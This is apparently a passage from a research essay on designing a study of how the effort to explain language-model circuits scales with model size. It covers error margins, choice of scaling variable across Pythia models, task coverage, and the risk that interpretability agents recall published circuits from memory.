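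The standard should include predicting the model's behavior on changed inputs, like the random letters in the Chinchilla study. Otherwise, a quick but shallow explanation of a large model could count as finished. The team should also log time spent on software and new methods separately, and treat the time spent on any unfinished explanation as a lower bound.

People get faster with practice, so if researchers began with the smallest model and worked upwards, their experience would hide some of the growth in effort. They could avoid this by assigning models and tasks in random order.

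The number of explanations needed depends on how much effort varies for reasons unrelated to size. Suppose it typically varies by a factor of two, and the team studies five evenly spaced sizes over a hundredfold range. With one explanation per size, the exponent would have a margin of error of about ±0.37, which could raise or lower the estimate for the illustrative frontier model almost 30-fold. With ten explanations per size, the margin would shrink to about ±0.12, and the estimate could be off by a factor of about three.

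Those 50 explanations would take 0.2 researcher-years if each took a day, or 30 researcher-years at the pace of the copy-suppression study. A large laboratory could staff the work at either pace.

Measured hours would also make the choice of scaling variable less important. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-6.9B, parameters grow 43-fold, heads 7.1-fold and layers 2.7-fold. If the team found that effort grew 7.1-fold, that result would be the same whichever variable was used.

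| Scaling variable | Exponent that fits | Growth factor for the illustrative frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.52 | 109 |
| Heads | 1 | 69 |
| Layers | 2 | 69 |

The estimates for parameters and layers now differ by a factor of 1.6 instead of 970. Much of the disagreement in the first table comes from giving every variable an exponent of 1, when one set of measurements would give each variable a different exponent. To find out which variable drives effort, the team would need models with the same number of parameters but different depths.

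The study would measure only the effort per behaviour. If the number of behaviours also grows with model size, the exponent for total effort is the sum of the two exponents. For example, if the number of behaviours grows in proportion to parameters and the effort for each doubles with every tenfold increase in parameters, the total exponent is about 1.3.

Every model in the family also has to be able to do the tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied one task in five Pythia models and found that the four larger ones got at least 92.9% of answers right, but the smallest got 30 to 67%, so the researchers had to treat its results separately. Limiting a study to such tasks leaves out abilities that only large models have, such as Chinchilla's ability to choose the letter of the right multiple-choice answer. These abilities may be harder to explain, and no smaller model can serve as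 a baseline for them.

AI agents could repeat the test cheaply on many more behaviours, but the results would be reliable only for circuits that nobody has published. In an example from the 2026 paper *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, GPT-5 described GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit from memory, including the positions of particular heads. It also credited the work to Anthropic, although researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley discovered the circuit. An agent that can recall the answer for the small model but not for the large one would make effort seem to grow much faster with model size than it does.
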